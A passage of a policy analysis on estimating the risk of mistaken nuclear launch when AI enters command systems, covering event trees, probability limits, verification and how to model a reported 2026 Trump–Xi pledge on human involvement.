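To estimate the chance of an accidental launch, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram of everything that has to go wrong in sequence. Saltini and Pan describe one that starts with software reporting a threat that doesn't exist. The table adds invented numbers to a version of that tree.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
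| Software invents a threat | 0.1 a year |
| Backup systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 |
| Operators don't find the error in the source data | 1 in 10 |
| A leader launches on the resulting recommendation | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying these gives 0.00001, or one in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the proposed limit. The government would have to make the software more reliable, improve the checks, or leave AI out of this part of the system. A promise to keep a human in the loop would require none of these changes, because the operators and the leader are already there.

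Armed forces already use limits like this for equipment. The US Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) requires the probability that faults cause an inadvertent programmed launch to be below one in a trillion per land-based missile over the system's lifetime. For accidental ignition of a missile's engine, the limit is one in 10 million. The criteria also require that no two independent human errors can lead to a launch.

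The table's entry for authorisation, however, is "not applicable". Safety evaluations of aircraft must assume that someone has already activated the authorisation device, while evaluations of land-based missiles may count the protection it provides. The table sets no limit on the chance that a president gives a valid order because of a false warning. That probability is the most important one for an escalation model, and it is much harder to estimate than the probability of a circuit fault.

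Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their methods are weaker for human and organisational failures, and that governments may find they can't quantify the risk with confidence. No government could confirm a limit of one in 10 million a year from experience, so it would have to multiply estimates of separate parts, including how often officers and leaders make mistakes under extreme stress. Barrett and colleagues' mean estimate for nuclear war begun by mistake, 2% a year, is 200,000 times the limit. Their estimate may be far too high, but the gap suggests how much a government would have to prove.

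Rivals would also have little chance of checking the result. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of how the United States tests its nuclear command system, notes that quantitative performance data remain classified. A state could claim to have met the limit as easily as it can claim that humans are in control, so the limit doesn't remove the problem of compliance.

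Saltini and Pan go too far in writing that, without such a threshold, promises to keep humans in the loop provide "little more than an illusion of safety". If officers catch nine false judgments in ten, keeping them in charge is a real protection even if nobody has calculated the total risk. But their proposal would make a government ask how well its officers catch false judgments, which the verbal promises don't. It may be most useful inside a government, for comparing a command system with and without new software.

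### A procedure for modellers

A modeller who wants to use a promise can take the following steps:

1. Quote the text, with its date, its source and its legal status. If there is only an official's summary, say so.
2. Name the event it covers, and the events in the model that it doesn't.
3. Estimate compliance and effectiveness separately. Evidence that a state keeps its promises is not evidence that its officers catch mistakes.
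4. Give a range for each, for the crisis in the model and not for an ordinary day.
5. Report sensitivity, meaning how much the result changes when each input moves across its range.
6. Never enter zero on the strength of a promise.

### The Trump–Xi understanding

The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi is a good test because it is recent and loosely worded. No agreed text has appeared, so the modeller has to quote Bessent's televised summary of 20 November that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne also reports his view that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. That view concerns the temptation to cheat to win a technological race, which is different from the fear of losing one's leaders and missiles in the next half hour.

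A nuclear launch by a machine that nobody supervised would presumably be covered. A launch that a president orders because of a false warning would not, since a human is involved. Nor would a small strike by an autonomous drone that starts a larger war, unless both governments considered the strike major. Older automatic systems are a less clear case, because a launch system that follows a few fixed rules might not count as either "artificial intelligence" or "super intelligence". Bessent spoke of "SI", and according to CBS News the White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's English version of the Chinese account from Shenzhen still uses "artificial intelligence".

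A state is more likely to comply with a loose promise that a person will be "involved", because this is easy to satisfy. But that person may do no more than press a button, so a false judgment is more likely to get through. Suppose that the risk per crisis without human control is *a* = 0.01, that *c* is the chance that the state complies, and that *r* is the chance that the person approves a false judgment. A strict promise with *c* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.05 leaves a risk of 0.0024 per crisis, while a loose one with *c* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.4 leaves 0.0043. A modeller who looked only at compliance would prefer the worse promise. If the person approves everything, the risk stays at *a* even if the state complies.

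The modeller might start with a range for compliance of 70% to 99%. Treating the understanding as a statement that is easy to make, with the same 90% and 70% as before, raises that range to between 75% and 99.2%. The shift should be smaller still for China, because Beijing has not confirmed that it made this promise. If people approve between 1% and 50% of false judgments, the estimate falls from between 2.0 and 65 wrongful launches per 10,000 crises before the understanding to between 1.8 and 63 after it.

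The result is far more sensitive to other inputs than to whether the modeller believes Bessent. If *a* could be anything from 0.001 to 0.1, it alone changes the answer a hundredfold. Raising the upper limit for *r* from 50% to 100%, to allow for someone who approves everything, lifts the top of the range from 63 to 100 per 10,000. These figures are for one country, and a model of a crisis between the United States and China needs a separate set for each, because either could launch by mistake.
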